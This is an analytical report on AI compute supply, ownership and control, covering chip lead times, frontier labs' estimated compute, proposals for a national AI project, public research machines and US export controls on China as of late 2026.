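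The supply of computing power depends on suppliers' confidence in demand as well as on construction times. Suppliers would quickly notice if US technology companies cut their infrastructure spending. The Bank of Korea estimated in October that such a cut could leave South Korean exports as much as $100 billion below its earlier forecasts. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC's Wei said in early 2026 he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, since TSMC was about to invest more than $50 billion to meet it. TSMC later sent teams to the United States to check whether cloud companies' data centers were on schedule and had power. Wei said the results were encouraging, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. TSMC then kept its 2026 capital spending at $60 to $64 billion, up from about $41 billion in 2025.

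### Epoch AI's argument for a slowdown

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that compute growth will slow combines the limits on money with the limits on building. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows what returns a very large investment in AI will bring. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.
2. Investors will therefore expand in roughly tenfold steps and wait for the returns on each.
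3. Larger steps take longer, because at each new scale a lab needs something that takes longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that a tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.
4. Investors will therefore wait longer for results at each step, and compute will grow more slowly.

The third step rests on estimates for each scale of investment. A lab that spent less than $30 million could rent chips almost at once, and one that spent up to $1 billion could buy them in about six months. Beyond that, the estimates can be compared with more recent evidence:

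| Lab's investment | What it has to wait for | Epoch AI's estimate (2025) | What happened or what suppliers now say |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | A data center | 1–2 years | Colossus took 122 days |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years | Abilene took about two years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a fab | 2 years | Packaging tools alone take up to 8 months |
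| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years | Wei's figures add up to 3–5 years |

Epoch AI applied the argument to OpenAI, which it estimated had over $15 billion of compute in 2025. At the 2.2-fold annual growth Epoch AI had estimated, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is slightly less than two tenfold increases. Adding a year for each would only move the date to about 2032. The rest of the delay arises because Epoch AI lets the added lead times accumulate from step to step, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that investors wait. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but a later caveat treats eight months as the main estimate and four months as a possible lower one.

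### What 2025 and 2026 showed

OpenAI has not slowed down yet. It plans to triple its spending in 2026, which is well above the 2.2-fold growth in Epoch AI's example. If its power capacity reaches 5.5 GW at the end of 2026, that capacity will have grown about ninefold in two years, almost as much as in the two years to the end of 2025. An extra year of lead time should have made growth noticeably slower in the later period.

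OpenAI's plans for 2027 do show a slowdown. If its "low double-digit" target means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take two and a half years. That is about half a year longer than before, or half the delay that Epoch AI predicted. But 12 GW is only one reading of the target, and companies often miss such targets.

Investors could learn whether AI would make money before a new data center was finished, because the labs were already selling the output of older ones. The assumption that they had to wait was the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in a single quarter, much faster than anyone could build data centers. Large sites also open in phases. The capacity of the world's largest data center grew about fifteenfold between September 2024 and November 2026.

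Labs also grew by renting compute that already existed, which has almost no lead time but can't go on indefinitely.

The evidence on fabs is more favorable to Epoch AI. Wei's figures are close to its estimate, and nobody has found a way to build a leading-edge fab in 122 days. But the chips that labs installed in 2025 and 2026 came from fabs that TSMC had started years earlier. The main test of Epoch AI's argument will come in the late 2020s, when growth depends on fabs that companies are only now deciding to build. Labs could postpone some of the effect on their models by giving training a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI thought this could let them keep increasing the compute for individual training runs fivefold a year for another year or two.

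### The limit that binds now

Chips, and the memory that goes into them, seem to be the tightest limit at the end of 2026. TSMC's Wei said in June that customers wanted more than the company could supply and that "we are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Consistent with this, TSMC is reportedly considering raising packaging prices by as much as 20 percent and advanced wafer prices by 5 to 10 percent.

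If buildings or power were scarcer than chips, delivered chips would pile up waiting to be installed. At CoreWeave, the wait instead shrank to weeks during 2025, though this is only one company's figure and it is a year old. Microsoft complained in October that other companies were delivering capacity late, which suggests that finished data centers are also scarce in some places, although those companies may themselves have been waiting for chips.

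Memory is likely to stay in short supply the longest. Packaging capacity may double in 2027 and new TSMC fabs will open, but SK Hynix's Indiana plant won't produce in volume until 2029. Power could become the main limit for data centers due in 2028 or later, especially if Texas and other states with many projects stop approving grid connections. Funding is harder to predict because investors could change their minds within months, while shortages of fabs and power plants develop gradually, with years of notice.

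### Slow to build, quick to reassign

A decision to build more compute has its full effect only after the lead time. Meanwhile, the compute already on order keeps arriving. If the world's stock grows by a factor $g$ each year and the lead time is $L$ years, the stock will have grown by

$$g^{L}$$

before the decision makes a difference. With growth of 2.5 times a year and a lead time of two years, that is $2.5^2 \approx 6$ times. A government that orders a new data center in a crisis will receive it in a world with perhaps six times as much compute. Emergency powers might shorten the wait for a building or a power connection, but not by much for a fab.

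Restrictions can take effect sooner if they apply late in the process of adding computing power. A ban on connecting finished data centers to the grid would have an effect within months, as would export controls on finished chips. A ban on new fabs would have little effect before about 2030. The Texas pause applied early, to projects still waiting for permission to connect, so any effect on AI compute will probably appear in 2028 or later. By then, developers may have moved some of the projects to other states or built their own power supply.

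Reassigning chips that are already running is much faster than building new capacity. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 required no construction. A lab can move its own chips between uses without a contract, as OpenAI did in July when it gave more compute to monitoring. Some chips suit customer traffic better than training, and a lab has promised part of its capacity to customers, which limits how much it can move. But even 10 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 174,000 H100e, more than the largest data center in the world had fifteen months earlier.

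## Who controls the hardware

Chips already in use can switch quickly from one job to another, but only if someone has the authority to reassign them. Control over AI compute consists of four powers, often held by different parties: supplying the chips, owning them, choosing what they work on, and forbidding or compelling a particular use. For example, Nvidia supplies most of the chips that OpenAI uses, Microsoft and other cloud companies own them, OpenAI decides what they run, and the US government limits where Nvidia can sell them.

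### Suppliers

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the world total. Buyers have even less choice further back in the supply chain, where they depend on TSMC and the Dutch company ASML. Only ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk.

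In a shortage, a supplier can decide which customers wait. It loses most of its control over a chip once the chip is sold, though Nvidia does track where its chips go. Nvidia's annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from its customers.

Google and Amazon depend less on Nvidia because they design their own chips. Google's TPUs made up about three-quarters of the computing power it owned at the end of 2025. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to avoid relying on one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. But Epoch AI thinks Amazon's Trainium2 chips still accounted for about half of the power capacity Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

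### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most, mainly because of its TPUs. It owned the equivalent of nearly 5 million H100 chips, about a quarter of the world total. Meta had roughly a tenth.

Epoch AI gets these figures by dividing chip sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It uses "owner" loosely, since outside investors own part of some of SpaceXAI's data centers and will own part of Meta's Hyperion campus, and a company may have pledged its data center as security for a loan. Epoch AI counts chips that a lab rents as the cloud company's.

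The other 29 percent comes to about 5.8 million H100e. SpaceX, Chinese companies, and small cloud companies such as CoreWeave own much of it, but Epoch AI can't identify all the owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that governments and universities held a smaller share of the computing power in large clusters than they used to.

### Users

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute the five main frontier labs use, whoever owns it. These are its figures for December 2025:

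| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent interval (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

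The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 percent of the world's running chips if the total was 16 million H100e, or about half if it was 12 million. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent.

The order of the top two, OpenAI and Anthropic, is uncertain. OpenAI's figure rests on its own disclosures, but Anthropic's starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. OpenAI had a motive to make its rival look small. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, or that much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. The spending figures don't clearly show that the memo was wrong, but they give no reason to think it understated Anthropic's compute.

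For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with everything Google owns and works down. It assumes that 69 percent of Google's chips were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI then guesses that DeepMind's models and research took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest. In millions of H100e:

$$4.98 \times 0.69 \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.58$$

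The 35 and 57 percent figures are the weakest parts of the calculation and account for most of the width of DeepMind's interval. Google owns three times as much compute as DeepMind uses because some chips aren't running yet, others serve cloud customers (including Anthropic), and others are used for search or to select advertisements. Similarly, Epoch AI assumes that about half of Meta's running chips are used to recommend posts and advertisements.

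A lab that rents chips may get them through an intermediary, since Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to its own customers. Anthropic wants fewer intermediaries, and Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it plans to set up its own data centers. Under the plan, called Anthropic Direct, partners would provide the sites, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic would lease the computing capacity. According to UA.News, the aim is to depend less on suppliers that are also competitors. Anthropic would still be leasing, but it would have more say over the equipment.

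### Who decides what the chips do

A lab that rents chips normally chooses what to run on them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute among different uses, but estimates that at least 66 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

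Within Anthropic, a small group ultimately makes that decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Together, the founders and employees can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The trust would take over once enough founders had left, but Mowshowitz considers it a corporate governance body rather than a safety one. At Google and Meta, executives of the parent company decide how much compute the lab gets.

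### A lab that rents from its rival

In May 2026, Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, gaining capacity equal to almost a quarter of what it had used at the end of 2025. SpaceX also owns SpaceXAI, which competes with Anthropic.

SpaceX had little use of its own for Colossus 1. It had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Musk said that SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2. After meeting Anthropic's leaders, he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector", and he offered capacity to other AI companies that try to benefit humanity, according to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*. Three months earlier he had accused Anthropic's AI of bias. An owner can judge the character of its tenants however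 it likes, and can change its mind.

Anthropic's control over the chips it rents from SpaceX depends on the contract. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for chips at both Colossus sites, and after the first three months either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. By October the companies had enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion in total, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one of the two main agreements and March 2027 on the other. The notice period is still 90 days, so SpaceX could take back the first part of the capacity by early April.

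At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX two-thirds more each month than it spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026. It couldn't build a replacement in 90 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* lists agreements for up to 10 GW with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but Anthropic is still waiting for much of that capacity.

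SpaceX would also lose a lot of money if the deal ended. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. But SpaceX told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" in that case. This is believable during a shortage, and SpaceX already has other customers. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October.

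So Anthropic chooses the workload, but SpaceX can end the arrangement, at a price, which lets it influence what Anthropic runs without inspecting it. Tenants generally can't leave easily either. About 80 percent of the $518 billion that Anthropic expected to spend on compute over a decade was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the capacity, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic would therefore still owe nearly the full rent under a rule that left chips idle, but it could earn revenue under one that moved them to serving customers.

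### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines

Epoch AI's high estimate is that the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers made up a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, or about 435,000 H100e. OpenAI probably can't move these chips to research, because Microsoft owns them and decides how many to use. OpenAI supplies the models and used to receive 20 percent of the revenue from these services, but it has received none since the companies renegotiated their deal in April 2026.

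Epoch AI leaves these machines out of OpenAI's total but includes their equivalent in Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to run its models for their customers and books all the revenue. This was roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Counting compute by who pays for it is reasonable for comparing businesses but works less well for measuring control, since Anthropic may be no more able than OpenAI to switch such machines to research.

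Which machines count as a lab's matters for any rule about compute shares. OpenAI used about half of its own compute for research in 2025. Adding Microsoft's 435,000 H100e to the compute that serves customers would cut that share from 50 percent to 40 percent without changing how any chip is used. A company that had to reduce its research share would have good reason to argue for the wider definition. Counting only machines that the lab can reassign would prevent this, and Microsoft would be responsible for its own machines.

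### China's share

Governments hold most of the power to restrict AI hardware. So far, the US has used it mainly to limit sales, through export controls on chips and on the memory and machines needed to make them. China has used it too, telling Chinese AI companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 after the US approved the sales. Both governments care about China's share of the world's compute. Estimates of that share range from 5 to 15 percent because they count different things.

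| Source | China | US | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031, from Epoch AI's ownership data | 5% | not given | Peak speed of chips that Chinese companies own |
| Europe 2031, from the same data | 11.5% | not given | Power capacity of the same chips |
| Epoch AI's customs estimate | about 10% | 72% | Where chips have ended up since 2022 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 15% | about 75% | Performance of the large clusters in its dataset |

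The first two rows come from the *Compute Forecast* of Europe 2031, a scenario that builds on AI 2027. Both rows describe the same chips, but Chinese hardware makes up more than twice as large a share of the world total by power capacity as by computing capacity, because it is less energy-efficient. The customs estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, dates from October 2026 and includes chips that China makes itself. The study of supercomputers is older and covers only the clusters its researchers could find. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also puts China at about 15 percent.

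The ownership data leave out smuggled chips, so the 5 percent is probably too low even as a measure of ownership. They also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as do Epoch AI's separate estimates of smuggling. US rules generally allow these rentals, which 80,000 Hours calls the largest channel through which China gets American chips. Tencent, for example, has a deal to rent top chips from Oracle, and ownership data would credit those chips to Oracle. Chinese labs use chips credited to other companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

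### Sixteen times as much compute

80,000 Hours puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's, without explaining how it got the number. The figure compares countries, though people sometimes apply it to the leading labs. The ownership data would give the same ratio if US companies owned 80 percent of the world's compute and Chinese companies owned 5 percent, which is plausible because the five hyperscalers and SpaceX together already had about 74 percent. The gap is much smaller when compute is counted by location, with a ratio of about 7 in the customs estimate and 5 in the supercomputer study.

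Most of the evidence on labs is about spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese startups MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI outspent the two startups by even more. But ByteDance and Alibaba are much bigger than those startups. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that US labs had 10 to 100 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. He probably knows his own team's supply better than his rivals'.

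The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as US companies on AI chips in 2025, and it estimates that sanctions make their compute about 60 percent more expensive. These figures imply that US companies bought about $4 \times 1.6 = 6.4$ times as much compute. The ratio between the two countries' top labs could still be as high as 16, but nobody has published a calculation that supports that figure.

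### Does concentration make compute easier to govern?

With so few suppliers and owners, a government has few companies to deal with. Officials could inspect five hyperscalers far more easily than five hundred small cloud companies. An owner also knows how many chips each customer rents and can cut a customer off.

But a rule for the hyperscalers alone would not cover 5.8 million H100e, almost as much as all five frontier labs used at the end of 2025. Long contracts already cover much of that capacity, so a lab couldn't easily move there, but Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how quickly a large block can change hands. A rule for every owner above a certain size would work better than a list of companies.

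Because there are so few companies, each one also matters a great deal. If SpaceXAI alone refused to follow a rule, 10 percent of the five labs' compute would fall outside it, and if OpenAI alone refused, 28 percent would. Either company could use that to bargain over the terms. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as already setting a condition: it will accept outside evaluators on its own, but other steps to pace AI must apply to the whole industry.

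Relying on hardware owners to enforce a rule is also a problem because they compete with their tenants. Google sells computing capacity to Anthropic, designs many of the chips Anthropic uses and builds rival models. If a government asked Google to check how Anthropic used the chips, Google could learn about a competitor's research and would have an excuse to interrupt it. SpaceX would be in the same position.

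Concentration therefore helps most with rules that count or withhold chips, because owners and suppliers can carry them out with records they already keep. It helps less with rules about how chips are used. From Google's public disclosures, for example, Epoch AI can only place DeepMind's compute between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The power of the large firms is a good reason to give inspection to someone who doesn't compete with the labs, but not to spread the same chips across many more companies, which would make inspection harder.

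## What governments can build, buy and withhold

Private companies paid for most of the AI compute described so far. A government that wants more control can buy its own compute, take charge of what companies already have, or stop other countries from getting it. The largest plan of this kind would copy the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a project its top recommendation. The goal would be artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

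### A national AI project

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, which Berg and Ho (2025) wrote for Epoch AI, estimates how much compute the United States could assemble this way by the end of 2027. In their scenario, the government starts the project, pools the companies' AI compute, and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and Apollo at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion.

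Three years of Apollo-sized budgets would pay for a training run of this size:

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times 2.44 \times 10^{11} \times 2.2 \times 10^{10} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29} \text{ FLOP}$$

The calculation assumes that 80 percent of the budget goes to hardware, bought over three years while performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year. Each dollar initially buys $2.2 \times 10^{10}$ 16-bit operations per second. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed, and switching to 8-bit numbers doubles that speed.

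Berg and Ho also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to US customers and projected a total of 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. Under the same assumptions, that many chips would perform about $1.9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 100 days. Berg and Ho give $3 \times 10^{29}$ for this step but use $2 \times 10^{29}$ as their headline figure. The headline figure is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest known training run when they wrote. They think a national project could reach that scale about two years ahead of the existing trend, and that pooling the companies' chips would gain about one year even without much other help.

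Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. They put the 27 million H100e at 7.4 GW, or about 270 watts each, while OpenAI's fleet used about 1,100 watts per H100e at the end of 2025. Two more years of 40 percent annual efficiency gains would bring that down to about 560 watts, and the project would need 15 GW. They seem to have assumed that a chip working at 40 percent of its peak speed draws only 40 percent of its full power. They expected the gas plants due to open in 2027 to power the whole project, but those plants would supply only 8.8 GW.

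### Private spending has passed the Apollo level

A budget of $244 billion a year was huge for AI when Berg and Ho wrote. In 2026 it would make the government about as large a buyer as Amazon, which plans $220 billion of capital spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the year's spending by the biggest US technology companies at $670 billion, and worldwide spending on data centers at almost $1 trillion.

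Some of that money goes to other countries or to ordinary computing. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counted only AI-related investment inside the United States and still arrived at Apollo's share of the economy:

| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% |
| Apollo program at its peak | 0.8% |
| AI investment inside the US, first quarter of 2026 | about 0.8% |
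| Capex of the biggest US technology companies, 2026 | about 2% |
| World spending on data centers, 2026 | about 3% |

The spending may well last longer than Apollo's peak did. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports a consensus forecast that hyperscaler capex will be roughly 3 percent of GDP in every year from 2027 to 2029.

Private companies could reach 27 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 23 million in 2026. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027, it alone will have about 21 million, assuming 560 watts per H100e.

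### What a government could add

A government could still put the chips under one authority. The five main labs together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, and Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. No company could do this by spending money, because its rivals would have to agree to be absorbed.

Governments could also use emergency powers to give a project priority over other customers. The Defense Production Act lets the federal government require companies to fill its orders first. Federal agencies invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and the Manhattan Project used a similar priority rating, AAA. Berg and Ho suggest using the act to get gas turbines early and to requisition electricity from plants near a large site such as Abilene. A government could also approve permits and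 grid connections faster, which would help most with data centers planned for 2028 or later.

Priority orders mostly redistribute what factories already produce. The US government could order Nvidia to deliver finished chips to a national AI project first, which would leave fewer for other customers. It has no such authority over TSMC's factories in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea, and extra spending does little to shorten the time it takes to build a new fab. A war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons to start a national project, would also cut off much of the project's chip supply.

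Research also causes delays, because the smaller experiments before a very large training run have to build on one another and a lab can't do them all at once. Berg and Ho suspect that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff effort than expected. A run 500 times larger than any before it would need several rounds of experiments, however many chips the government had collected.

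### Public compute for research

The public machines that researchers can use today are tiny by comparison. The main US program is the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Its first new supercomputer, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026, a little over a year after the Energy Department and AMD agreed to build it. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reports that Lux has more than 4,000 AMD chips and a peak of 20 exaflops ($2 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 10,000 H100e. AMD shared the cost and in return gets about half of the machine's time, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). That leaves the Genesis Mission with about 5,000 H100e.

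Los Alamos National Laboratory expects two more supercomputers, Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028, according to Bennet's *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026). Oak Ridge's Discovery is also due in 2028. Companies contribute too, and MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports $2.5 billion in computing resources and technology from partners in the Genesis Mission's first year. Twenty federal agencies have committed a total of more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), though much of that will pay for things other than chips, such as test beds and datasets.

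Little of the Genesis Mission is for AI safety. Ten of its original 26 challenges concern nuclear systems, according to POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* (2026), and others cover the electricity grid, fusion and materials. The largest award in the main funding round, $60 million over three years, went to a project to build nuclear plants faster and more cheaply (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). The separate National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, suits safety researchers better because it offers academics computing time contributed by agencies and companies.

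The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 of the same type. Together with Lux, they come to about 40,000 H100e, or 2 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The European Commission plans to build AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, so one gigafactory could hold several times the compute of all three machines combined.

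China's figures are larger but harder to interpret. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a total of 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing power in June 2025, or roughly 800,000 H100e. The central government promotes these centers, but the total doesn't show how much of their capacity is public or open to researchers. China also has the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, but that ranking is based on the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations, so it is a poor guide to AI capacity.

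### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, created the Alignment Project to fund independent alignment research. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the fund exceeds £27 million, including $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) from OpenAI. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million and may also get access to compute, but OpenAI doesn't say how much compute.

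At the same exchange rate, the fund is worth about $36 million. OpenAI plans to spend that much on compute every six or seven hours in 2026. Spent entirely on renting chips at the $1.80 per H100e-hour that OpenAI paid in 2025, the fund would cover about 2,300 H100e for a year. A £1 million grant spent the same way would cover 85 and leave nothing for salaries.

This hardly matters for some of the work, because the fund supports research in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, where a few good researchers may need little computing power. OpenAI argues that independent researchers are most valuable for unusual ideas like these, while the labs are better suited to studies that need frontier models and a lot of compute. But if outsiders can't afford those studies, they can't check the labs' results either.

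### Export controls in December 2026

Governments have affected AI compute more by restricting access to it than by building it. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules, and in December 2024 the bureau extended them to high-bandwidth memory.

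In January 2026 the US government loosened its export rules for Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100. Companies could apply for licenses to sell it to China under conditions listed in the Federal Register (2026). One was that shipments there stay below half of shipments to US customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that the new rules would allow sales of about 890,000 chips, including similar ones from AMD. Beijing discouraged purchases, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licenses, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

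Chinese companies could legally rent AI chips overseas until November. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Tencent had a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and that customers in Southeast Asia had signed contracts for five to seven years.

A rule that the bureau released on 16 November is meant to close this route. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Tencent's deal is for 20 times as many chips, each faster than an H100. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.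 Most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, unless the buyer is a US company that files monthly reports.

The rule covers chips already in use as well as new shipments. If a foreign data center starts renting covered chips to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs permission, even though the chips haven't moved. The US government is regulating who may use a computer in another country, which earlier controls on shipments didn't do. The limit applies to each data center or group of linked ones, so a company could perhaps still rent small amounts in many unconnected places. That would be enough to serve customers but awkward for training a large model.

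Congress may go further. By 4 December, the relevant committee leaders had cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defense act, but neither chamber had yet passed the final package:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress more oversight of chip exports.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
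- The Match Act would push allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, and would apply US controls to their companies if negotiations failed. Companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines already in China.

The administration has worked with lawmakers on the bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

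### What the controls have done to Chinese compute

The limits on memory and manufacturing equipment have worked better than the limits on finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

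Memory is the main obstacle. By Epoch AI's estimate, only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The rest rely on old stockpiles, smuggled memory or a slower substitute, and the stockpiles should run out this year. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but in 2028 Nvidia will still have about 11 times as much usable memory as China can make for Huawei, and it will get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei chips made with Chinese memory alone would therefore provide about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Restrictions on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, also keep Huawei's manufacturer about two generations behind TSMC.

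Finished chips have been much harder to keep out. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China (90 percent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just below the export limits. It expects American chips to provide two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress had forecast that overseas rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

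Enforcement can change this. After Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports under US pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. But some of the trade may have moved elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims only that its estimate of China's compute is right to within a factor of ten. With that much uncertainty, it could be hard to tell whether a rule had a moderate effect or none.

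### The dispute over tightening them

Supporters of tighter controls argue that exports would quickly give China computing power that its own industry can't produce. The Institute for Progress calculated that, without exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Even the 890,000 chips allowed in January would roughly match Huawei's output for the year.

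Every chip made for China also uses scarce factory capacity. The Institute for Progress argues that chips for US customers compete with the H200 for wafers, memory or packaging, so selling to China means fewer chips for American buyers.

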